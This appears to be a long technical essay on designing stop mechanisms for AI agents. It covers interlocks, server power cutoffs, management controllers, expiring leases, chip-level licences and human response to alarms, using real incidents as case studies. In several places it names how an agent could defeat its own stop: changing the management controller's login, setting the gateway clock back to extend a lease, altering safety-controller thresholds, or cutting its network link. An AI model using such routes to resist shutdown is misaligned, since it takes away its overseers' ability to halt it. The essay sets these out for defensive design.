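Suppose an agent controls a pump that fills a tank. The agent sends a speed request through the harness to the pump's controller, which sets the motor drive. The motor gets its power separately, from an electrical panel through two contactors. A float switch at the top of the tank and a stop button beside the pump can each open those contactors. The agent can still request full speed after the water lifts the float, but the motor has no power and no message can restore it. Someone has to lower the water and press a reset button at the pump.

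A hardware interlock works the same way whether the agent is mistaken, hacked or hostile. In a robot cage, for example, a switch on the gate cuts motor power when a person walks in.

The protection fails if the agent gains a way to control the motor's power supply. This could happen if an installer lets the pump's ordinary controller operate the contactors, or adds a remote reset to avoid walking to the pump. An assessor should therefore trace the motor's supply cable as well as the path of the agent's commands.

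An interlock also enforces limits only on what somebody chose to measure. The float switch prevents an overflow, but the agent could still fill the tank with the wrong liquid.

### Therac-25 and the fuses on the Therac-20

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a radiation machine that could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. AECL had earlier helped build the Therac-20, which had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits to monitor the electron beam. The Therac-20's computer mainly added convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL left out some of this hardware and relied more on software for safety.

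*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a safety analysis that AECL carried out in 1983. AECL excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It estimated the probability of "Computer selects wrong energy" at 1 in 100 billion and gave no justification for the figure. AECL installed eleven Therac-25 machines, which gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

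Two of those patients were treated at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. In both cases, the operator entered X-ray treatment by mistake, changed the entry to electrons, and started the beam. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator finished the correction within that time, one part of the software did not register it, while another part moved the equipment in the beam's path to match the new entry. This left the beam and the equipment set for different treatments, and the software did not check for a mismatch.

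After the first Tyler overdose, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. One reportedly told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The machine returned to service on 7 April, and the second overdose followed four days later. That patient died within three weeks. AECL later measured a dose of 25,000 rads under the same fault. An automatic cutoff worked, but it needed three consecutive high readings, which took 0.3 seconds, and by then the machine had delivered the overdose.

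At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger wondered whether the Therac-20 had the same fault. Its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week when a new class of students began using it, then stopped tripping for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen triggered the same bug. It was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

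The Therac-20 and Therac-25 radiation therapy machines are about as close to a controlled comparison as accident history offers. The same software bug blew fuses on the Therac-20, which had independent hardware interlocks, and killed people on the Therac-25, which did not. But the interlocks had also hidden the bug. Nobody had connected the blown fuses with the software, and AECL reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25. Anyone running an agent behind an interlock should therefore investigate every trip. If a float switch has cut a pump's power six times this month, the agent controlling the pump is faulty, even though the tank has never overflowed.

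AECL's first remedy was to tell hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch beneath it. The redesign that followed the 1987 recall included hardware safeguards against software errors. Some hospitals had acted before the redesign, including a clinic in Vancouver that added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant.

In *The Therac-25*, written three decades after the accidents it describes, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups designers still use. An assessor who sees "hardware interlock" on a drawing should check whether a program stands between the sensor and the contactor.

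### Triton and programmable safety systems

Oil and chemical plants often use programmable safety controllers, because a few relays cannot easily shut down equipment such as a hot reactor in the right sequence. In 2017, attackers got into the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (FBI, 2022) traces their route from the office network through the plant's control network to the safety system. There they installed malware called Triton, which altered the program in the controllers' memory and gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

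The plant escaped partly by luck, because bugs in the malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down automatically. The investigation that followed found the malware. If it had worked as intended, the operators might not have learned that their emergency shutdown no longer worked until they needed it.

Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis of Triton, which it calls TRISIS, found that the malware relied on no inherent weakness in the controllers. The FBI, however, describes a vulnerability that the manufacturer fixed in a new version in June 2018, though older versions remained in use. A physical key sets each controller's operating mode. According to Wypior, in *TRITON's Tactics and Techniques in the ICS domain*, Triton could reprogram a controller running in "Program" mode. Nobody can turn the key over a network, but it gives no protection if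 staff leave it in the "Program" position. The FBI advises plants to audit the keys, show operators an alarm whenever a controller is in that mode, and keep safety systems on isolated networks.

An agent could cause the same kind of damage without hostile intent. If it maintains plant software and can reach the workstation that programs the safety controllers, it might "correct" a shutdown threshold that keeps interrupting its work. The safety system counts as exposed on the dependency list if the agent has that access. A sensible design would use programmable controllers for the ordered shutdown, keep the agent off their network, and hard-wire a few trips for the worst hazards, using devices such as float switches that have no program to change.

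### Four places to cut a server's power

Software agents usually run on computers with no motor to disconnect, so the equivalent is to cut the computer's power. In a typical data centre, electricity comes from the grid or a generator, passes through a battery system called an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), and reaches each server through a breaker and a power strip. A cutoff stops the server only if no battery or generator on the server's side of the break can still power it.

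| Cutoff | Who can reach it | What it depends on | What else it stops | Effect of batteries and generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Anyone with its login and a network route | The controller, the network and the login | Everything on that server | None, because it switches off the server itself |
| Switched power strip | Remote staff with a login, or someone at the rack | Its network link, if staff use it remotely | Anything else on the same outlet | None, unless a battery sits between the strip and the server |
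| Breaker | Someone with access to the electrical panel | A correct label | Every device on the circuit | The server keeps running if the breaker is on the grid side of the UPS |
| Room emergency power off | Anyone in the room | Sound wiring to every power source | The whole room, sometimes including cooling | It has to disconnect the batteries as well as the mains |

Opening a breaker upstream of the UPS can leave an agent running on battery power. If the battery lasts ten minutes, the agent in the earlier example could send another 1,200 wrong payments. With a generator, it could continue until the fuel ran out. OTAVA's *Mid-Michigan (MM1) Data Center Utility Power Interruption* (2026) reports that when a data centre in Michigan lost utility power on 18 July 2026, it switched successfully to generator power and every system kept operating.

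### Server management controllers

A baseboard management controller is a small computer built into a server that lets administrators turn the server on and off remotely. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) describes these controllers as working separately from the server's operating system, even when the server is shut down. An administrator can therefore switch off a frozen server. Moore (2026) points out in *Lights Out* that the controller itself stays on until someone removes the mains supply. This means anyone with the controller's login can also turn the server back on.

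The separation is weaker in the other direction. On many models, according to Moore, an administrator on the server can send commands to the controller over an internal connection without a controller password. An agent with administrator rights on its own server might therefore be able to change the login its owner needs to stop it. Some controllers also share the server's network port. NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) warns that even with a separate management network, owners often overlook shared login and logging services, which reconnect the two networks.

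The controllers can have serious security flaws. On 1 April 2026, Cisco disclosed one in its own controllers, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. An attacker with network access and no login could change any user's password, including an administrator's, and take over the controller. Cisco released updates but had no workaround for customers who could not install them. It knew of no malicious use at the time.

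Attackers have exploited a flaw in controller software from AMI, another supplier. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 10 out of 10 and quotes the security firm Eclypsium, which found that an attacker could use the flaw remotely or from the server's internal connection. The US government added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025, according to GCVE's *CVE-2024-54085*.

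Owners can reduce the risk by installing updates and keeping the controllers off the internet, but many do not. Moore's scan found 83,659 management controllers reachable from the public internet, along with 875 power distribution units, a category that includes switched power strips.

### Power strips and breakers

A switched power strip can turn individual outlets on and off over a network. Unlike the management controller, it cuts power to the whole server, including the controller. Many servers have two power supplies, often connected to different strips, so the person or script operating the strips must turn off both outlets.

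Staff may be unable to reach a remotely controlled power strip when the network fails. In May 2026, a router hung at one of Rutgers University's ocean-monitoring stations. Rutgers' *Outage Information* (2026) records that staff could not reach the networked power switch, so someone had to reboot the router by hand. A strip that staff may need during a network failure should have its own connection, or a person nearby who can pull the plugs.

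A breaker works without a network, but it may supply much more than one server. On 26 August 2026, a single breaker tripped at the University of California, Davis, and took down parts of two computing clusters, according to HPC at UCD's *Hive* (2026). Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026) describes scheduled electrical maintenance at an AI cloud company in March 2026 that also unintentionally cut power to racks running the region's networking and control services.

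Losing cooling is another hazard. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025) describes a UPS failure there in August 2025 that shut down the chillers and water pumps as well as many racks. The data centre overheated, and staff had to start turning off the computers that were still running. Someone who opens an unlabelled breaker could cut the cooling by mistake and leave the agent running.

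Even a server with its own circuit needs a labelled breaker, and someone should test once that opening it turns the server off. The breaker should also accept a padlock. Some servers start automatically when power returns, and the agent may start with them, so the stop lasts only if nobody can casually close the breaker.

### Emergency power off

Many server rooms have a button that cuts all power at once. In a room at UC San Diego, *Emergency Power Off* buttons sit by each exit under protective covers, and anyone may press one if there is danger and no staff member is available. Such buttons may still leave a battery connected. IBM's *Unit emergency power off* describes a server with its own switch and an optional internal battery. The room's button disconnects that battery only if someone has wired the button to the server.

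On 6 August 2026, the data-centre company Cologix had an unintended emergency power off at its MIN1 site. Cologix (2026) told customers that both UPS systems there went offline at 1:53 p.m. and that power returned to normal 55 minutes later. Some customers in other buildings also lost service because their connections ran through MIN1. The next morning, staff traced the shutdown signal to an old control line connected to a panel in a shared electrical room controlled by the landlord. Contact inside the panel during electrical work on the building had completed the circuit.

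Both UPS systems responded to the same signal, so having two gave no protection against it. The details also suggest that completing this circuit triggered the shutdown, whereas a machine's emergency stop works by breaking a circuit. If so, a broken wire could have disabled the line without anyone noticing. Cologix disconnected the line and now has exclusive control of the signal. An assessor should check for forgotten shutdown lines, which can let an outsider stop the system, and for missing ones, which can leave a battery running.

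An accidental press can also endanger people far from the button. On 29 August 2021, the New York subway's control centre lost power. WSP's *New York City Transit Rail Control Center Power Outage Issue* (2021) found that someone had most likely pressed an emergency power off button, which had no protective cover. Newsday reports that the outage stranded more than 600 riders on 80 trains. Many climbed down onto the tracks, and crews had to search the tunnels before service could resume.

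TechTarget says these buttons should be used only for threats to life or major property damage, such as fire or electrocution. Most agent incidents do not justify pressing one, so a business with no smaller cutoff forces its staff to choose between pressing the button anyway and leaving the agent running.

### Copies, clouds and damaged data

A cloud customer cannot cut a server's power, because the provider owns the building and other customers may share the machine. The customer can only stop a virtual server through the provider's software, which depends on the control plane, the same layer that failed at Fly.io. In an interview for *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" and stopping AI on a global scale almost impossible.

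A local power cut doesn't stop copies of the agent on other machines or jobs the agent has already handed off, such as a queued purchase that no longer needs the agent's token. The cut also erases the server's memory, which may hold the only list of those jobs, so there should be a copy of the list on another machine.

Sudden power loss can damage data or delay recovery. *Azure West US Power Failure* (mohitmishra786, 2026) reports that after an electrical failure hit Microsoft's West US cloud region on 7 February 2026, unhealthy storage held up recovery for nearly 20 hours. Later that month, a short circuit at Nebius triggered the protection in a UPS, and Nebius (2026) found that storage conflicts then kept some virtual machines from starting. Both accidents were much larger in scale than switching off one server. Most databases can recover from a sudden power cut by replaying a log, but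 the owner should test that before relying on it.

For an agent on a single server, it usually makes sense to try killing the process first and to cut the power if that fails. The attempt needs a time limit, because an agent making two wrong payments a second will make 60 of them while someone spends 30 seconds looking for the right command.

### Scores on the dependency list

The table covers a hard-wired stop on a machine the agent commands, and a breaker for a server in the organisation's own building. The breaker is between the server and all batteries and generators.

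| Item | Hard-wired stop | Breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Not needed | Not needed |
| Operating system | Not needed | Not needed |
| Network | Not needed | Not needed |
| Name lookup | Not needed | Not needed |
| Identity service | Not needed | Not needed, unless an electronic lock controls the door |
| Cloud provider | Not needed | Not needed |
| Power | Not needed, because losing power stops the machine | Not needed, because a person opens it by hand |
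| Staff access | Separate for the button; not needed for an automatic interlock | Separate: someone who can reach the panel and knows which breaker to open |

These are the best scores of any channel so far, but they apply only when someone is standing at the equipment. Operating the same cutoff through a management controller requires a working network and a login, and an agent with administrator rights may be able to change the controller. A programmable safety controller counts as exposed if the agent can reach the workstation that programs it. The hard-wired stop also halts only the machine, so an agent that was running a pump can still send email after the pump stops.

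## What the agent does when the stop signal cannot arrive

Someone has to be next to a breaker to trip it, and revocation only works over a working network. If an agent runs in a distant building and the link to it fails, nobody can send it a stop signal. The alternative is to give the agent a permission that expires unless someone keeps renewing it. If contact is lost, the renewals no longer arrive, and the agent stops when its permission expires.

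### Leases, heartbeats and watchdog timers

A lease is permission to act for a fixed time, such as 60 seconds. A controller outside the agent renews it by sending a heartbeat, a short signal repeated at regular intervals. A gateway tracks the time left and blocks every action once the lease runs out.

In many monitoring systems, a program sends heartbeats to its monitor to show that it is still running. A missing heartbeat reveals a crash, but a runaway agent keeps sending them. In a halt channel, the heartbeat therefore has to come from whoever has the authority to stop the agent.

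If the gateway freezes, a hardware watchdog timer, like the one SBD uses in server clusters, can restart the gateway's computer or switch it off. If the gateway's program resets the timer only while it holds a valid lease, the timer runs out both when renewals stop and when the program hangs. The gateway should have no lease after a restart, because otherwise each reboot would give the agent another 60 seconds.

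Zhu and Wang consider leases and heartbeat-renewed credentials effective ways to limit how long an agent keeps its authority after losing its controller, provided every use of that authority goes through the check. Queued work may bypass it.

### How long the agent can run after losing contact

**longest running time = remaining lease + clock error + longest uninterruptible action**

Suppose the payment agent from the earlier example works under a 60-second lease, which the gateway renews every 15 seconds. The gateway's clock may lose up to 1 second over the lease, and a payment takes up to 5 seconds to complete once it has started. If the link fails just after a renewal, the agent can run for up to 60 + 1 + 5 = 66 seconds. If the link fails just before the next renewal, 45 seconds of the lease remain and the agent can run for up to 51 seconds. In the worst case, the agent can start payments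 for 61 seconds, so at two a second it could start about 122.

The operator can use this limit without hearing from the agent. If the gateway works as designed, the agent has stopped once 66 seconds have passed since the last renewal.

Each term can be much larger than it looks. The gateway should count the 60 seconds from when it requests the renewal, because counting from the reply would let a slow network lengthen the lease. An agent that can set the gateway's clock back can extend its lease indefinitely. If one action is a 20-minute database migration, the bound rises from about a minute to about 21 minutes, unless the database checks the lease again before committing the result.

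### False stops on a poor network

If the gateway tries to renew a 60-second lease every 15 seconds, it gets three attempts before the lease ends, at 15, 30 and 45 seconds. If all three fail, the agent stops by mistake. The table shows how often that would happen if the network lost attempts at random and the agent resumed at the next successful renewal.

| Renewal attempts | 1 in 100 attempts lost | 1 in 10 attempts lost |
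|---|---|---|
| Every 30 seconds (one chance) | About 29 false stops a day | About 260 a day |
| Every 15 seconds (three chances) | One every six months | About 5 a day |
| Every 10 seconds (five chances) | One in about 3,000 years | One every 13 days |

Real networks are worse than the bottom row suggests, because they tend to lose signals in bursts. A router that takes 50 seconds to restart would stop the agent under the settings in every row. Sending heartbeats more often doesn't help, because the outage blocks all of them, just as a shared fault disables a third similar channel along with the first two.

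A longer lease helps, but it lets a faulty agent run longer. Five minutes would cover most router restarts but raise the worst case from about 122 wrong payments to about 600. The owner can instead give risky actions short leases and routine ones long leases. For example, the agent could need a renewal within the last minute to pay a new payee, but could keep reading invoices for an hour after its last renewal.

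If someone has to clear five false stops a day by hand, they will soon clear them without checking, or lengthen the lease until the false stops no longer happen.

### Fail-closed or fail-open

A lease is fail-closed. To compare it with a fail-open design, let q be the chance that the agent is doing harm when contact is lost, U the harm it would do before contact returns, and S the harm of stopping it:

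**fail closed if q × U is greater than S**

If one lost connection in 1,000 coincides with a faulty agent that would cost £1 million, failing open costs an average of £1,000 per lost connection. Stopping is better if an unnecessary halt costs £500 and worse if it costs £5,000. Nobody will know q precisely, but writing down the comparison exposes two common mistakes. The first is treating a lost connection as unrelated to the agent's behaviour, when q is far higher if the agent damaged its own network link or an attacker cut the link to keep it running. The second is calculating S for one agent when the same fault would stop hundreds.

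In a hospital, an agent might adjust the rate of a drug pump. If the link goes down, the patient still needs the drug, but the right dose can change within the hour and nobody may be watching the agent. One option is for the agent to lose its power to change the rate while the pump continues at the last rate a clinician approved and a bedside alarm calls a nurse.

There is a stronger reason to keep going in electricity supply, because the storm that cuts the control link may come when the grid most needs adjusting. If an agent manages thousands of home batteries and they all switch off together when they lose contact, the sudden change could disturb the grid. A better default is for each battery to switch to a simple local rule that needs no agent, at a slightly different time from its neighbours. This still prevents a hijacked agent from controlling the batteries.

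Both arrangements depend on something simple that can take over. Road traffic is harder, because a driverless car in the middle of a junction cannot safely do nothing.

### The Waymo blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may proceed, and it waits until they answer. Waymo (2026) told the state's regulator that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had few problems until about 5 p.m., when requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

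Waymo's vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in that area and period. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The local transportation authority, SFCTA, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to be a count of stops, since Waymo had only 829 vehicles there. SFCTA also reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand.

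A small overload can cause long waits. In an invented example, if staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 70 arrive, 600 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the newest will wait ten minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) emphasizes that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, whereas Waymo's filing attributes the problem to the backlog. A late reply has the same effect as a lost one on a car that cannot proceed without an answer.

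*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a working fire, and firefighters had to move one at the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. The agency cautions that the effects of the stalled cars are difficult to separate from those of the blackout.

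The city used the hotline to get stalled cars moved. SFCTA reports that Waymo said at a March 2026 hearing that the surge in requests had delayed both its remote assistance and its hotline. The overload that stopped the cars therefore also delayed the city's efforts to get them moved.

Philip Koopman, who had criticised the Cruise robotaxi's decision to pull over, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's traffic jams looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith puts more weight on the design in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. A car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not has arguably failed to reach a safe condition. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. The two arguments are compatible, because waiting is reasonable for one uncertain car,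 but the company had to plan for hundreds of cars waiting at once.

No regulator has established the cause. California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an expansion of the service in August 2026, after staff had asked for Waymo's procedures for handling disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout. Staff replied that road safety was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and that wider policy belonged in a separate proceeding. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules that address several of the same problems, without mentioning the blackout. Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order, and give crews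 access to a manual override.

Waymo now has an alert for sudden surges in requests and can mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. But after gridlock on 4 July 2026, the mayor wrote that the manual overrides had reportedly not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, robotaxis caused more jams when they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Days later, Waymo paused rides before a forecast storm arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Stopping early is also fail-closed, but it lets the cars park out of traffic while staff and the network can still help.

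### Deepwater Horizon's deadman system

A deadman system acts when a person or a signal disappears. The Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had one in its blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. If the preventer lost contact with the rig, the system was supposed to close the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the drill pipe and seal the well.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 2* (2014) explains that the crew had to arm the system by hand. Once armed, it acted only if three things failed at once: power and communication from the rig, communication between the preventer's two control pods, and hydraulic pressure from the rig. Requiring all three failures reduces false stops, which matter because a stop cuts the drill pipe, but the system does nothing while any of the three still works.

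On 20 April 2010, gas from the well exploded on the rig at about 9:49 p.m. A few minutes later, a crew member pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have closed the ram, but there was no sign that it worked. The explosion had probably cut all three connections by then, so the deadman system should have taken over.

Either pod could have closed the ram by itself, but both had wiring faults. In the blue pod, missing or disconnected wires falsely indicated that power and communication from the rig had been lost. The pod began monitoring for the remaining conditions on battery power, which drained its battery before the day of the explosion. In the yellow pod, a valve was miswired so that its two coils opposed each other, which should have kept it shut. The system probably worked because a second fault, another dead battery, disabled one coil and let the other open the valve.

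The well still did not close. The drill pipe had buckled to one side, so the blades only partly cut it, and oil began to flow again through the damaged pipe. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board calls this the most likely sequence, though other investigations reached different conclusions.

An equivalent test of an agent's lease would have to check more than whether the countdown reaches zero, because a gateway might block new payments on time while payments continue from a batch file it has already released. The deadman's faults also stayed hidden because normal drilling never used it. The wiring would have failed the manufacturer's factory tests, but at the time neither US regulations nor recommended industry practice required anyone to test the system.

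### The Waterfall train accident

On 31 January 2003, a train driver had a cardiac arrest near Waterfall, south of Sydney. The train had a deadman pedal that would cut the power and apply the brakes unless the driver held it in a set position. According to Research Data Australia's summary, the official inquiry found that the weight of the collapsed driver's legs kept the pedal in that position. Railway Gazette reports that the train accelerated downhill for 2 kilometres and entered a 50 km/h curve at 117 km/h. Seven people died and 42 were injured. The guard could have applied the emergency brake but did not.

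According to the World Socialist Web Site (2003), an expert testified to the inquiry that he had pointed out this weakness in 1994 and 1999 and recommended a vigilance device, which checks that the driver is alert. A rail committee rejected the idea because it expected the train's motion to shake an unconscious driver's foot off the pedal.

The pedal measured force as a proxy for an alert driver. An automatic heartbeat is a similarly flawed proxy for an attentive operator. If a script renews an agent's lease every 15 seconds, the renewals show only that the script is running. They continue when the operator has gone home, fallen ill or lost access to every screen.

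A person asked to press a key every minute would tire and soon do it without thinking. In its report on another train accident, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) warned that vigilance controls may work less well on busy city railways because of drivers' workload. A program could instead renew the agent's 60-second lease, but only while independent checks confirm, for example, that payments are within their usual range and monitoring data is still arriving. A person could then renew a second, longer lease, perhaps every hour, by answering a question about what the agent is doing. The agent would need both leases to act.

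### Chips that need regular authorisation

Some researchers want to build the lease into the chips that run AI models. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, described one version to Hall: "Every minute, some message must come in." Without that message from the authorities, the chip would not operate.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes using the firmware of existing chips to disable them unless they have an unused licence from a regulator. Firmware is a single point that a skilled attacker could target, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls an essential part of the chip's work, such as addition or routing data.

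A block on the chip generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to an authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip is switched on and falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work and the chip's results become useless. An old licence can't be reused, because each request has a new random number.

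The allowance counts operations, so there is no clock to tamper with, but an idle chip can keep its permission as long as it stays switched on. Petrie estimates that each block would need 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them.

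A deadman design is useful because nobody can reliably send "off" to a stolen chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection. Stopping an agent that has just started sending wrong payments is a different problem. Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that chips keep working through network failures, but that is far too long to wait in such an emergency. Nitzberg's one-minute signal would stop the agent in time, but any interruption longer than a minute could stop every chip that relied on it. A chip also cannot single out one agent, so everything else running on it would stop too.

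The main objection is that whoever controls or disrupts the signal can stop everyone. According to Petrie, destroying all the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, and cutting the network would disable them once their allowances ran out. An attacker who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences and defeat the off-switch. The proposed defences include keeping backup keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and carrying licences by hand on storage devices.

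Petrie also suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence together, so that no thief or government could issue one alone. But if three of five parties must sign each renewal, any three can shut down every chip by not signing, whether deliberately or because they have lost their own connections. The paper leaves open who the parties should be, mentioning national regulators or countries that have signed an agreement.

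Someone designing a halt channel today can't use any of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. A lease in the organisation's own gateway has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because a fault in the controller stops every agent that depends on it. Giving each group of agents its own controller would limit how many agents a single fault stops.

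### Score on the dependency list

In the table, the gateway runs on its own computer, which the agent cannot access, and every action with an outside effect passes through the gateway. A program renews the lease automatically.

| Item | What the stop needs once renewals cease | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The gateway's computer, or its watchdog timer if it freezes | Separate; exposed if the countdown runs in the harness |
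| Operating system | The gateway's system and clock | Separate; exposed if the agent can change either |
| Network | Nothing; losing it stops the agent | Not needed |
| Name lookup | Nothing; losing it stops the agent | Not needed |
| Identity service | Nothing | Not needed; exposed if the agent can obtain the key that signs renewals |
| Cloud provider | Nothing, if the gateway is in the organisation's own building | Not needed |
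| Power | Nothing, if actions cannot bypass a gateway that has lost power | Not needed |
| Staff access | Nothing after a lost connection; otherwise someone to withhold the renewal | Not needed, or separate |

The network and name lookup would be shared dependencies for most other remote stops. Here the agent needs both in order to keep running, so every "not needed" that relies on a lost connection also marks a way that a healthy agent could stop by accident. If the agent misbehaves while the network is healthy, renewals continue until a check fails or a person intervenes.

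## How people act in an emergency and what controls suit them

Every halt channel except automatic trips and expiring leases depends on a person to use it. People fail at this in four ways: they don't notice the problem, they notice but don't act, they do the wrong thing, or they can't reach the control. Each failure needs a different remedy. A louder alarm, for example, may help someone who hasn't noticed the fault, but it won't help someone locked out of the server room.

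### Not noticing

Staff at Knight Capital had 89 minutes of warning before their trading software did any damage. In late July 2012, the firm installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the stock market, but a technician missed one of the eight. According to the US securities regulator's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), the missed server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails about the resulting error before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them on arrival, and nobody acted on them.

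Once the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. That account pooled trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades came from. It had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, raised no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Anyone watching had to remember the limit and compare it with figures that might be out of date.

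Too many warnings can hide a fault as well. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up in a vessel that should have been draining. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, about one every 2.4 seconds. If they had split the alarms between them and spent five seconds reading each one, they would have needed slightly more than 11 minutes.

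An alarm for a runaway agent therefore has to be rare and look unlike routine messages. It should show the limit beside the current rate, as in "120 payments a minute, limit 20", so that people don't have to remember the limit, as users of Knight's monitoring screen did. Ninety-seven identical warnings should appear as one warning with a count. The alarm should go to a named person, then to a second if the first does not acknowledge it within, for example, 30 seconds. A designer can also count the alarms in the busiest ten minutes of the last bad day's log and ask whether one person could have read them.

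For fast agents, the alarm should also trigger an automatic hold. At Knight, certain strategies of one trading group already shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits, but the system that sent the faulty orders had no such cutoff.

### Noticing but not acting

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The moving steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, about 12 people walked past before someone called 911, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey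 died ten days later.

The video doesn't show what the riders were thinking. Some may have thought he was asleep and not noticed the emergency. Others may have assumed that somebody else had called for help. Kellian Pletcher, a neighbour who organised a vigil, told Cambridge Day that people "don't know what to do other than look away." The two who pulled at him had clearly noticed and were willing to help, but they may not have known about the button or realised that a passenger could stop the machine.

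After news coverage of the video began in May, the transit authority, the MBTA, started making announcements about the stop buttons. On 31 July, the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. This time the rider just ahead pressed the stop button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The rider went to hospital with a hand injury.

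Two cases are too few to show that the announcements made the difference. In July, the accident happened right behind someone who was well placed to see it and reach the button. News of McCluskey's death had also spread, and could have alerted riders without any campaign. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports a third case consistent with an effect from the announcements, in which passers-by pressed the stop when an escalator trapped a rider in June, and the rider was unhurt. But we would need to know how often riders pressed the button before February to make a comparison, and a prompt stop that leaves nobody hurt seldom makes the news. The cases do show that a marked button can go unused while a man chokes beside it, and that an untrained passer-by can use the same kind of button in time.

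Perez cites a study of security-camera footage that found at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Many people may therefore be willing to help but not know which control to use.

Training and an explicit rule do not guarantee that people will abort when they should. A landing approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is still too fast or too far above its descent path when it passes a set height. Airlines require pilots to respond with a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. Pilots practise go-arounds and have the controls at hand, yet only about 3% of unstable approaches end in one, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project cited by Perez.

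One likely reason is that most of those landings turn out fine, so each one makes the rule look overcautious. The crew is also close to finishing. Someone supervising an agent that has moved 90% of a database is in much the same position, because stopping has an obvious downside and carrying on has usually worked.

Aviation uses automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. An agent's owner can go further by making the agent stop unless a person decides to let it continue. For example, when payments cross a threshold, the gateway can hold new ones until a person releases them. If that person hesitates, the agent stays stopped. Every false alarm interrupts legitimate work, so this default suits actions that are hard to undo.

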